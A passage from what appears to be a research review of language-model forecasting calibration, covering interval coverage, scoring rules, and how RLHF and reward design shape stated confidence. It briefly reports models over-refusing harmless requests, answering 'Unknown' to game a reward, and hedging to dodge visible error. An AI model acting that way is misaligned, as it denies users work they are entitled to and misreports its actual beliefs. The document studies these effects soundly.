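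A 90th percentile that is too high does not by itself show overconfidence. In the example above, the second forecaster gives a 10% chance of more than 50,000 cases. If the right chance is 0.1%, that forecast is too close to 50%, as a hedged forecast of an unlikely event would be. Merrill and colleagues also found that more capable models gave wider ranges. The reversal therefore shows that these models' errors were more serious, but not that the models were more certain.

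Coverage, or how often outcomes fall below each stated quantile, is better evidence about confidence. At 210 turns, only 61% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentiles, so events with a stated chance of 10% happened 39% of the time. Lee and colleagues report a similar failure at the low end, where about half of the treasury outcomes at the longest distances fell below the stated 10th percentile. If the models had hedged, fewer than 10% of outcomes would have fallen beyond each of these percentiles.

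Coverage was even worse for measles, but mostly because forecasts were too low. Sixteen weeks ahead, only 21% of outcomes fell below the forecast 90th percentile. The more capable models had better coverage but worse scores, which is possible because a few enormous overestimates can outweigh many ordinary underestimates. At 21% coverage, the overestimates would have to be about 34 times as large as the underestimates, on average, to add as much to the total penalty. Some were certainly very large, since three models had average errors above 100,000 cases. Three older models from the French company Mistral had average errors of about 400.

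Merrill and colleagues attribute the reversal to high upper quantiles, which help in the rare cases of strong growth but hurt in the more common ordinary cases. The measles figures don't fit that explanation well, because overestimating the 90th percentile was the less common error there. The worst forecasts committed too much to a trend, but the typical measles forecast underestimated the rise.

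Conventional epidemic models are also known to overshoot peaks. According to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*, a combination of such models tended to predict much larger peaks than occurred in 2020–22. In the paper's examples from early 2022, however, the observed peaks fell within the four-week forecasts' ranges.

Language models' ranges are too narrow on ordinary news questions as well. For *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the world's silver shortfall in 2025, and let them search older news articles. The models' ranges should have contained 90% of the answers, but they contained 79.1% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 61.5% for the worst, DeepSeek v3.2. That share was lower for very large quantities and generally higher for newer models. Models also give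 ranges that are too narrow on questions that aren't about the future. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found that models' 99% ranges for rough estimation questions contained the true answer only 65% of the time.

### Base and instruction-tuned Llama models

More capable models tend to be larger and to have newer data and more elaborate training, so comparing models from different companies cannot show which of these matters. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared the base and "instruct" versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 at two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The base models were trained only to continue text. Meta trained the instruct versions further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

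All four continued the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series ten times each, and the spread of the ten continuations was the forecast. The table gives the CRPS 210 days ahead. The trimmed mean leaves out the best tenth and the worst tenth of the series.

| Model | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight lines, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
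| 70 billion, instruct | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405 billion, instruct | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

Larger size and further training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse than either did alone. In the smaller model, further training hardly changed the median but multiplied the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics, compared with 63% in the larger model. Sixteen days ahead, the four models had similar errors. The straight-line forecasts also changed little, so a general loss of numerical ability is an unlikely explanation.

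The experiment shows that further training can make numerical forecasts more extreme in one family of models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such training always pushes forecasts toward caution. It doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because Meta combined RLHF with instruction examples, safety measures and work on formatting, and did not release the intermediate versions. To treat all four models alike, the researchers also gave them bare lists of numbers with no instructions, an unusual input for a model trained to chat. They never asked for a probability or a quantile, so the experiment can't show how further training changes the confidence a model states.

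### Naming the subject and adding a caution

Merrill and colleagues found that adding a mild warning to the prompt, that the current trend "may or may not continue", had little effect. The correlation stayed at about −0.60 for COVID-19 and −0.50 for hyperinflation, though it weakened to −0.26 for house prices.

Telling the models what the numbers represented had mixed effects. Adding the country and starting date of a COVID-19 series raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, and the correlation for house prices rose by 0.86. These gains could reflect memory more than better judgment, because recent training text describes how the pandemic and the housing bubble ended. For measles, the researchers identified the series only as a communicable disease, without the place or year. The correlation at 20 weeks rose from −0.50 to −0.08, but it remained at −0.39 at 12 weeks.

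Naming the country and period made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts, although four models correctly described the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked about it directly. In one forecast of Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize them. It then continued, "But following the trend", and gave medians about seven million times too high. Those medians put a 50% chance on prices at least that high, so the model was committing to the trend rather than allowing a small chance that it would continue.

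Retraining can reduce this tendency when the right answer is known. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models put too much weight on recent returns. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, tested an open model, Qwen3-32B, on artificial series whose best forecasts they could calculate. When the values were independent of each other, so the latest ones didn't help predict the next, each one-point upward revision in the model's forecast left it 0.46 points too high on average. After the researchers trained the model on about 30,000 examples with correct forecasts, that figure fell to 0.07 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. This worked for forecasts one or two steps ahead, in series where the underlying rule stayed the same. The result doesn't show whether retraining would help when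 a trend suddenly breaks.

### Why yes-or-no scores miss the reversal

On yes-or-no questions about the same simulated worlds, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. Merrill and colleagues tested whether the question format caused the difference by converting the numerical forecasts into yes-or-no probabilities. For each quantity that can collapse, they calculated the forecast's stated chance that it would exceed its typical value. Scored this way, the forecasts had a correlation of +0.50 with capability, compared with −0.51 when scored by CRPS.

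The two forecasters in the example show how this happens. Both give a 50% chance to more than 1,000 cases, so they get identical Brier scores on that question. The second forecaster gives about a 25% chance to more than 2,000 cases, and the first gives less than 10%. When the answer is No, the second gets a Brier score of about 0.06 and the first gets less than 0.01, where lower is better. But the CRPS also includes the questions about 3,000 cases, 30,000 cases and every number in between, which nobody would normally ask. On measles, the more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds the researchers tried, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, so most of the extra CRPS penalty must have come from thresholds beyond those.

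Which score matters depends on the decision. A 90th percentile of 50,000 would be useless to a hospital that orders beds to match it. Someone who only wants to know whether cases will exceed last year's total may be better off with the more capable model.

Scores on yes-or-no questions can still reveal overconfidence, as they did in these worlds at 150 and 210 turns. But they don't measure the size of the largest errors, so they don't show the reversal between weaker and stronger models.

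### Choices that affect the result

The choice of series matters most. If a forecaster thinks explosive growth has a 12% chance of continuing, their 90th percentile should be in the explosive range, possibly in the billions. If they think the chance is 8%, the 90th percentile should be an ordinary number. On a representative set of series, a forecaster who correctly says 12% will sometimes score well with the enormous number, but it is always a mistake on a set where all growth breaks. The artificial epidemics, house prices, COVID-19 series and hyperinflations are all sets where growth breaks, so they show how models fail when a trend ends but not how often trends end.

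Asking for only five quantiles makes this worse, because a forecaster who sees a 2% chance of explosive growth must either ignore it or give it at least 10%. The Llama comparison avoids this problem because it used complete continuations.

Scoring in raw case counts also favours low forecasts, because it penalizes overestimated growth more than equally underestimated growth (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023, *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*). If a forecaster's growth rate is wrong by one percentage point a day for 210 days, the penalty is about eight times as large for an overestimate as for an underestimate. Taking logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring removes the imbalance. When Bosse and colleagues did this with European COVID-19 forecasts, the ranking of the forecasting models changed. Merrill and colleagues scored measles forecasts in raw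 counts, so part of the reversal there may depend on that choice.

The study also set most models to reason as little as possible on the epidemic and price series. The limited reasoning probably doesn't explain the results. Three leading models made similar measles forecasts at 16 and 20 weeks when they reasoned at length, and in the simulated worlds the reversal was, if anything, stronger among the 11 models that reasoned by default (−0.56, p = 0.07). The most capable model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, so the pattern may be different in the stronger models released since.

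### Timid probabilities and bold numbers

A model can hedge on yes-or-no questions and still give numerical ranges that are too narrow, and GPT-5.1 comes close to doing both. On the ForecastBench questions from mid-2026, its single yes-or-no forecasts were roughly right or slightly too close to 50%. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, its 90% ranges contained only 74.6% of the answers. The two tests used different questions, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

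On a yes-or-no question, a model can hedge by moving its probability toward 50%. A question about next year's prices has no equivalent midpoint, so the model has to choose a central number and decide how far to spread its quantiles around it. If it gets the central number by extending a trend, a spread of 20% on either side may look cautious but still miss every outcome in which the trend breaks.

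Another possible explanation, which applies to both formats, is difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on tasks from science trivia to logic puzzles. Most were underconfident on the easy tests and overconfident on the hard ones, as people often are, though the effect was much smaller in reasoning models. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death. On average, they gave their guess a 34% chance of being right to within a year, when the actual chance was about 10%. Michael and colleagues suggest that confidence is a noisy signal that responds too weakly to difficulty.

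Distant questions are often harder than near ones, so this could make the same forecaster underconfident at short range and overconfident at long range. For example, a model might give 80% both to near events with a 95% chance and to distant events with a 60% chance. Its recalibration slope would be 2.1 for the near events and 0.3 for the distant ones. A correction fitted to the near events would raise its distant forecasts from 80% to 95%.

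## How training changes stated confidence

Bridgewater's researchers attribute overly cautious forecasts to RLHF, while Nel suggests that RLHF makes models overconfident. Most studies that compare models before and after training on human preferences support Nel's view. However, these studies test models on facts and puzzles with known answers, and none of them measures how RLHF changes the probabilities a model states for future events.

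A language model can go through several kinds of training, which reward different things.

| Training | What earns a reward | Effect on a stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Giving a high probability to the next word of existing text | Favours the numbers people write |
| RLHF | Answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly | Favours numbers that look good to a rater |
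| Right-or-wrong training | Correct final answers | None directly |
| Training on resolved forecasts | A good Brier or log score | Favours numbers that match outcomes |

### Stated probabilities and word probabilities

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it assigns 80% to "Yes" and 20% to "No" when answering a question, those are its word probabilities. Its stated probability is the number it writes when asked for one, which might be "65%". Researchers who can't see the word probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

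AI forecasters use stated probabilities, but much of the best-known evidence on RLHF and calibration concerns word probabilities.

### What pretraining rewards

In pretraining, a model reads text and predicts each next word. If it gave the actual next word a probability of *p*, its penalty is −ln *p*. Suppose a certain word comes next with a true chance of *q*. Treating all other words as a single alternative, the expected penalty is

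−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. This is the log score, a strictly proper scoring rule like the Brier score, so a well-trained model's word probabilities should be close to calibrated.

Early tests supported this. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and took the probability a model assigned to each letter as its confidence in that answer. Larger models were generally better calibrated, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the pretrained GPT-4 was also well calibrated on part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

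*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that also covers answers longer than one letter. Suppose a model gives its top answer a 70% probability on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its training penalty by shifting some probability away from the top answer on those questions, and pretraining should produce such an easy improvement. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer, and it often can't if it reasons at length first. When Nakkiran and colleagues sampled repeated answers from models of many sizes, pretrained models were reliably calibrated if they answered directly, but not if they reasoned first.

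This theory gives little reason to expect calibrated forecasts from AI forecasters, because they usually reason before they answer. Pretraining also rewards a model for predicting text rather than events. If commentators write "60%" about events that happen 85% of the time, a model lowers its training loss by writing "60%" as often as they do. Models could therefore learn to hedge from human writing before RLHF begins.

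### Word probabilities after RLHF

GPT-4's calibration on the same exam questions became much worse after post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Kadavath and colleagues also found that their RLHF models appeared badly miscalibrated, but that raising a setting called temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. This change divides the log odds between any two answers by 2.5, so the RLHF models had been overconfident, which is the opposite of hedging. The correction corresponds to a recalibration slope of 0.4 and lowers a 90% probability on a two-option question to about 71%.

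Reinforcement learning concentrates a model's word probabilities on one answer because it rewards the best answer rather than a spread of answers. If there is a 70% chance that raters prefer answer A, the model gets the most reward on average by always giving A, so training pushes the probability of A's words toward 100%.

Training harmed the calibration of stated probabilities less than that of word probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in models that had already been through RLHF. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's calibration error was 0.140 for word probabilities, estimated from repeated answers, and 0.068 for stated ones. On science questions, stated probabilities lowered the error only from 0.256 to 0.234 when the model gave one guess, but to 0.065 when it listed four guesses with a probability for each. Asking the model to reason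 first did not help.

Tian and colleagues therefore showed that a model can state good probabilities even when its word probabilities are poor. They didn't measure stated probabilities before RLHF, so their results can't show whether RLHF improved or worsened them.

Later results on post-training are mixed. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that using a small pretrained model as a reference cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21% to 7%, which suggests that post-training had discarded useful information about confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their pretrained versions, and that their confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

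### Reward models that prefer confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) contains the most direct comparison of stated confidence before and after RLHF. The researchers tested two pairs of models. In each pair, one model had been trained to follow instructions and the other had also received preference training. Each model answered multiple-choice common-sense questions, then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread over much of the scale before preference training and concentrated at the top afterwards.

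To find out why, Leng and colleagues examined reward models, which stand in for human raters during RLHF. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to give the one people chose a higher score. The researchers took answers from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence rating to each, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). Given two copies of the same answer, a reward model consistently scored the one with the high rating above the other, even when people had rejected that answer.

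The training data for reward models rarely includes numerical confidence ratings, so this preference probably carries over from one for confident prose. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that reward models learn a bias from people who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

Leng and colleagues then ran RLHF themselves. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. The confidence figures are accuracy plus calibration error. This sum equals average confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level. Otherwise, the sum is higher than average confidence.

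| Training | Common sense: accuracy | Common sense: confidence | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 92.6% | 41.1% | 87.3% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 93.7% | 46.5% | 89.0% |
| RLHF with some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 99.7% | 44.1% | 98.8% |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 77.1% | 89.1% | 47.0% | 86.9% |

Ordinary RLHF raised confidence by only a point or two. Accuracy rose more, so calibration improved on both sets of questions, and on four of the six sets overall. Confidence rose to nearly 100% when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence rating, which let the reward model score the ratings. The effect was weaker in Mistral 7B, the other model trained.

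The corrected reward model had learned to prefer high ratings on answers people chose and low ratings on answers they rejected. Another of the researchers' fixes leaves the reward model alone and adds

2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − ½)

to the reward, where *r* is the score of the answer without its confidence rating, *m* is a running average of past scores and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. This improved calibration even more on most of the Llama tests, but it isn't a proper score. Because the reward changes in a straight line with *s*, a model that expects an above-average score earns most by claiming 100%, and one that expects a below-average score by claiming 0%.

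These experiments count against the claim that RLHF always lowers a model's stated confidence. But Leng and colleagues tested only facts, mathematics and reasoning, and a rater may judge a high confidence rating on a trivia answer differently from a high probability of an election result. They did not have a reward model compare two copies of a forecast that differ only in the final probability, for example 60% or 85%.

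### When a vague forecast earns more

RLHF could still teach hedging on forecasts if raters punish visible errors more than vagueness. Suppose raters use the Brier score but add a penalty when a forecast turns out to be on the wrong side of 50%, equal to *k* times its squared distance from 50%. A forecast of 50% never receives the extra penalty, because it is never visibly wrong. If an event's true chance *q* is above 50%, a forecast *p* of at least 50% has an expected penalty of

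*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)² + *k*(1 − *q*)(*p* − ½)².

This is lowest at

*p* = ½ + (*q* − ½) / (1 + *k*(1 − *q*)).

With *k* = 3, the best forecasts for a model to state are as follows.

| True chance | Forecast with the lowest expected penalty | Share of the distance from 50% that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89% | 87% |
| 85% | 74% | 69% |
| 75% | 64% | 57% |
| 60% | 55% | 45% |

For an event with an 85% chance, a forecast of 74% has an expected penalty of 0.166, compared with 0.183 for an honest forecast of 85%. Lowering the forecast to 60%, as in Bridgewater's illustration, would take a *k* of about 17.

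This rule shrinks forecasts toward 50% by a larger proportion when they are based on less information. For the two evenly matched companies, it would change the honest forecasts from 95% to 89% at one month and from 64% to 57% at twelve months, so the twelve-month forecast would lose more than half its distance from 50%. Raters with the same habit at every horizon could therefore produce hedging that gets worse at longer horizons.

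Without the extra penalty, *k* is zero and the best forecast is *q*. Shading the forecast doesn't help under a log score either. The expected log score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and its slope, *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A model that says 60% when it should say 85% loses an average of 0.0625 under a Brier reward and about 0.15 under a log reward.

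Raters who reward confidence have the opposite effect. If they use the Brier score but add a bonus of 0.2 times the forecast's distance from 50%, the forecast with the best expected score is 10 points further from 50% than the forecaster's actual belief. A forecaster who believes 70% would do best to state 80%.

Either habit could exist, and nobody has measured which is stronger for forecasts. Raters usually judge an answer before anyone knows the outcome, so the "visible error" may just be a forecast they find implausible. If raters consider anything above 70% reckless for an election ten years away, a model will learn to stay below 70% whatever the evidence.

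There is some evidence that RLHF can make models more cautious. OpenAI reported that RLHF sometimes made GPT-4 refuse harmless requests or hedge excessively, and gave vague instructions to raters as one cause. This evidence is about the wording of answers to possibly unsafe requests, not about probabilities. Companies' written rules on hedging may also make models more cautious. In contrast, further training made the Llama models' numerical forecasts more extreme.

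### Rewards for right answers

Reasoning models also train on problems whose answers a computer can check, typically with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.1, while "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks are graded this way too, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty.

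When the reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, nothing stops that confidence from drifting to 100%. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw this happen when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but the trained model's calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as its share of wrong answers. A model that claimed to be certain every time would get the same scores. On six other sets of questions, training raised calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46.

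The pretrained model was also overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.53 on the original questions. Evidently, a model that assigns good probabilities to words after pretraining doesn't necessarily state good probabilities in its answers.

Damani and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a Brier score to the reward, a method they call RLCR. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s* is the stated confidence, the reward is

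*c* − (*s* − *c*)².

A model whose answer has a chance *p* of being right gets the highest average reward by stating *p*, and that reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Calibration error fell to 0.03 on the original questions and 0.21 on the six other sets, and accuracy on the original questions was almost the same at 62%.

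A log score would not work here. A model that gave an answer with a 20% chance of being right, and honestly reported 20% confidence, would score −0.30 on average. It could score zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence. This can't happen with a yes-or-no forecast, because the question fixes the event and the model chooses only the probability.

### Training on resolved forecasts

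The same idea works for forecasts. Researchers set up the questions as in a backtest and reward the model's probabilities with a proper score.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 computer-generated ones, using the Brier score as the penalty. They used each question once, in date order. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news articles, using the log score.

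| Training and test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 study, 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.062 |
| *Future-as-Label*, 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| *Future-as-Label*, 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |

The 2025 result after training combines seven answers per question, which accounts for part of the gain. Its Brier score is still much worse than the market price's 0.151. In *Future-as-Label*, combining seven answers from the untrained model helped much less than training did.

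These studies concern real forecasts and stated probabilities, but they don't show whether the models were hedging before training. If 30% of the events happened, a forecaster who always said 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25 and a calibration error of 0.20. Qwen3-32B's results on Metaculus before training are close to those figures, but a confident forecaster who was often wrong could get similar ones.

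A proper score can also fail because of how the training algorithm uses it. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model answers 90% once and 100% once. The 100% forecast scores better by 0.01 nine times in ten and worse by 0.19 one time in ten, so it loses on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size, so the 100% forecast comes out ahead because it scores better more often.

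The 2025 study found this exaggeration in practice. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained OpenForecaster on about 52,000 open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They compared three rewards. Rewarding accuracy alone led to poor calibration. The RLCR reward improved calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with nearly zero confidence about 40% of the time. Adding an extra point for each correct answer reduced the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4% and improved accuracy.

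The expected rewards explain why. Under the RLCR reward, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.0025 on average, barely more than the zero for "Unknown". With the extra point, the same guess earns 0.0525. Under a proper score, evasion never has a higher expected reward than an honest forecast, but the difference can be so small that training fails to remove the evasion.

### The horizon problem

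Training on outcomes works only for questions that settle soon enough, because developers will have replaced a model many times before its ten-year forecasts settle. The questions in *Future-as-Label* ran from days to several weeks. Chandak and colleagues gave their model news up to one month before each question settled. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains continuously on live questions, but it can train on each one only after it settles.

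Even if the answers to distant questions arrived, a model would learn less from each one. In the example of the two companies, retreating to 50% worsens the expected score much less at twelve months than at one. Detecting the difference at two standard errors takes about 4 independent questions at one month and about 185 at twelve. Rewarding a model on a single outcome can also mislead it, even when the outcome is recorded correctly, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) raises the concern that such rewards teach models to favour reasoning that merely rationalizes the result.

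Training on questions that settled before a distant deadline would make the problem worse. Only a Yes can settle such a question early, so the model would learn to answer close to 100%. The 2025 study removed questions from its test set if their scheduled closing date had not yet passed, but it describes no such filter for its training set.

Training could use market prices in place of outcomes that aren't known yet. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses prices as estimates of the true probability where it doesn't use outcomes. But Page and Clemen found that prices on distant questions were too close to 50%, so a model trained to match such prices would learn to hedge on those questions even if its reward had no other flaws.

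A model that hasn't been trained on distant questions has to apply what it learned from near ones. It might give a market leader a 95% chance of still leading in twelve months because 95% was right for one month, or it might carry over a habit of hedging. Experiments on other kinds of transfer have had mixed results. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it could answer trivia questions. It was well calibrated on trivia but mostly underconfident on school mathematics. When they added three other kinds of task to the training, it became overconfident on mathematics instead. By contrast, training on forecasts improved OpenForecaster's calibration on factual and scientific questions it had not trained on.

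Chandak and colleagues also tested questions with dates up to 2028. Training made the model's answers 44% more consistent with each other on one measure and 19% more consistent on another. Consistency doesn't rule out hedging, though, since a model that gives 50% to both an event and its opposite is consistent on that pair.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could judge if a hypothesis was true from a series of experimental results in three areas of biology. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones about three-quarters of the time, but their Brier scores were no better than those of a constant 50% forecast. Their probabilities were generally too low, so moving them away from 50% would not fix the error. Training a smaller model with a proper scoring rule largely corrected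 this problem. When that model trained on two areas and was tested on the third, its calibration carried over, but much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not.

That is encouraging for long-range forecasts, but the test made calibration easy. Half of the hypotheses in every area were true, so a model that had learned this base rate in two areas already had the right one for the third. In forecasting questions, the base rate changes as the horizon grows, as Tetlock and colleagues' border questions showed.

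## Norms and habits of avoiding predictions

So far, "hedging" has meant giving a probability too close to the middle. But a chatbot asked about an election or a war years away may give no number at all. It can refuse to predict, list considerations without weighing them, call the event "possible", give a range that rules out almost nothing, or answer 50%. Forecasting benchmarks reliably capture only the last, because their prompts require a probability and their software discards or replaces other answers.

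### How non-answers affect a score

| Answer | Usual treatment in a test | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Dropped, or replaced with a default such as 50% | Invisible if dropped |
| Considerations without a number | Same as a refusal | Same as a refusal |
| "Possible" | Same as a refusal, unless researchers translate words into numbers | Depends on the translation |
| A very wide range for a quantity | Scored for width and coverage | Excellent coverage, poor overall score |
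| 50% | Scored in full | Brier score of 0.25 |

A benchmark that drops refused questions can make an evasive forecaster look excellent. Suppose half the questions are easy, with true chances of 95% or 5%, and half are hard, with true chances of 60% or 40%. A forecaster who gives the true chance on every question has an expected Brier score of 0.144. If the same forecaster refuses the hard half and the benchmark drops those questions, the score improves to 0.0475. If the benchmark instead enters 50% for each refusal, the score is 0.149. Since models have more reason to refuse distant questions than near ones, dropping refusals could overstate accuracy at long range and leave the evasion unmeasured.

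Vague words reduce accuracy only slightly if everyone agrees on their meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for chances of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. If a forecaster's "likely" events are spread evenly between 66% and 90%, reading every "likely" as 78% worsens the Brier score by only about 0.005. "Possible" has no agreed limits. If it covers 5% to 95% just as evenly, reading it as 50% worsens the score by about 0.07.

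An experiment in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) shows how a habit of retreating toward 50% can worsen a forecaster's score. Dai, Teehan and colleagues trained a small model on outcomes and human forecasts to adjust other models' forecasts. When they moved every human forecast in the training data halfway to 50% as a stress test, the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4's adjusted forecasts worsened from 0.126 to 0.157, and their calibration error rose from 0.036 to 0.174. The chance that they ranked an event that happened above one that didn't fell only from 0.744 to 0.733, so the small model, like the 60/40 forecaster, hedged but could still tell likely events from unlikely ones.

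### What developers ask of their models

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. The rules on factual uncertainty clearly apply to forecasts, but the separate rules on contested topics may not.

The first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, advised them in May 2024 to avoid giving numerical confidence levels unless prompted. It also ranked the possible answers to factual questions from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking is hard to apply to forecasts, because a forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong. A model that followed it would have to turn the 70% into either a flat prediction or a hedged one, and the ranking alone doesn't determine which. For example, if a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.6, a hedged wrong answer −0.2 and a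 confident wrong answer −1, a flat prediction is better whenever the chance of being right exceeds 67%. If a confident wrong answer is worth −3 instead, the threshold is 88%.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes expressing uncertainty among several ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes, and it gives each rule a level of authority. According to the list of rules in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, so a model may set it aside when the context suggests the user wants something else. "Assume an objective point of view" has a higher level, and only an explicit instruction can override it. Neither rule is a reason to withhold a probability from someone who asks for one, because a percentage already expresses uncertainty and doesn't take a side.

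OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed guidance written for models that didn't reason before answering. According to the same notes, OpenAI responded to complaints about style in March 2026 by changing GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT, to produce fewer unnecessary caveats, dead ends and "overly declarative" phrases. Users had apparently complained about both too much hedging and too little.

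In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Claude should also generally avoid deliberate vagueness, although it may openly decline to answer. A model that believes an event is 85% likely but states 60% would break these rules, as would one that calls the event "possible" to avoid giving a number.

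Anthropic asks Claude to show professional reticence on political topics. By default, Claude should present contested questions in a balanced way and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. This applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly.

A model that has learned to be careful with contested political questions may carry that caution over to forecasts that use the same words. "Would an invasion of Taiwan be justified?" is about values, so the rules on contested topics apply. "Will China invade Taiwan by 2035?" is about an event, so the rules on calibration apply. "Is Taiwan a country?" falls between the two. Anthropic's mention of ambiguous evidence makes this carryover slightly more likely, since the evidence about a war ten years away is ambiguous. But a probability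 is a way of reporting ambiguous evidence, and declining to give one doesn't make an answer more balanced.

Election forecasts raise a further concern because OpenAI has pledged not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". A campaign that used a model to convince its opponents' supporters that voting was pointless would violate this pledge, but answering one person's question about the 2032 presidential election would not.

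Written rules also describe what a company intends, and its models may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Neither company's rules include an instruction to move probabilities toward 50%, so if models do this, the cause is more likely to be their training, or a habit of caution that has spread beyond its intended topics.

### Stories set in the future

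The economists Van Pham and Scott Cunningham (2024) found an early sign that the form of a question can affect a model's predictions. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021, on events in 2022. They either asked for a prediction directly or asked for a story set later, in which characters looked back on what had happened. In one story, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gave a speech about the past year's economic data. They repeated each prompt 100 times. GPT-4 named the winners of major Academy Awards much more accurately in stories than in direct predictions, and its economic figures also improved.

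One explanation is that the models had relevant information but avoided using it when asked to predict. Another is that their training data included some of the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues later showed with GPT-4o that a stated training cutoff can be unreliable, and a model trained on reports of an awards ceremony could reveal the results more readily in a story than in a forecast. Repeating the prompt doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because 100 stories about one award still concern only one outcome.

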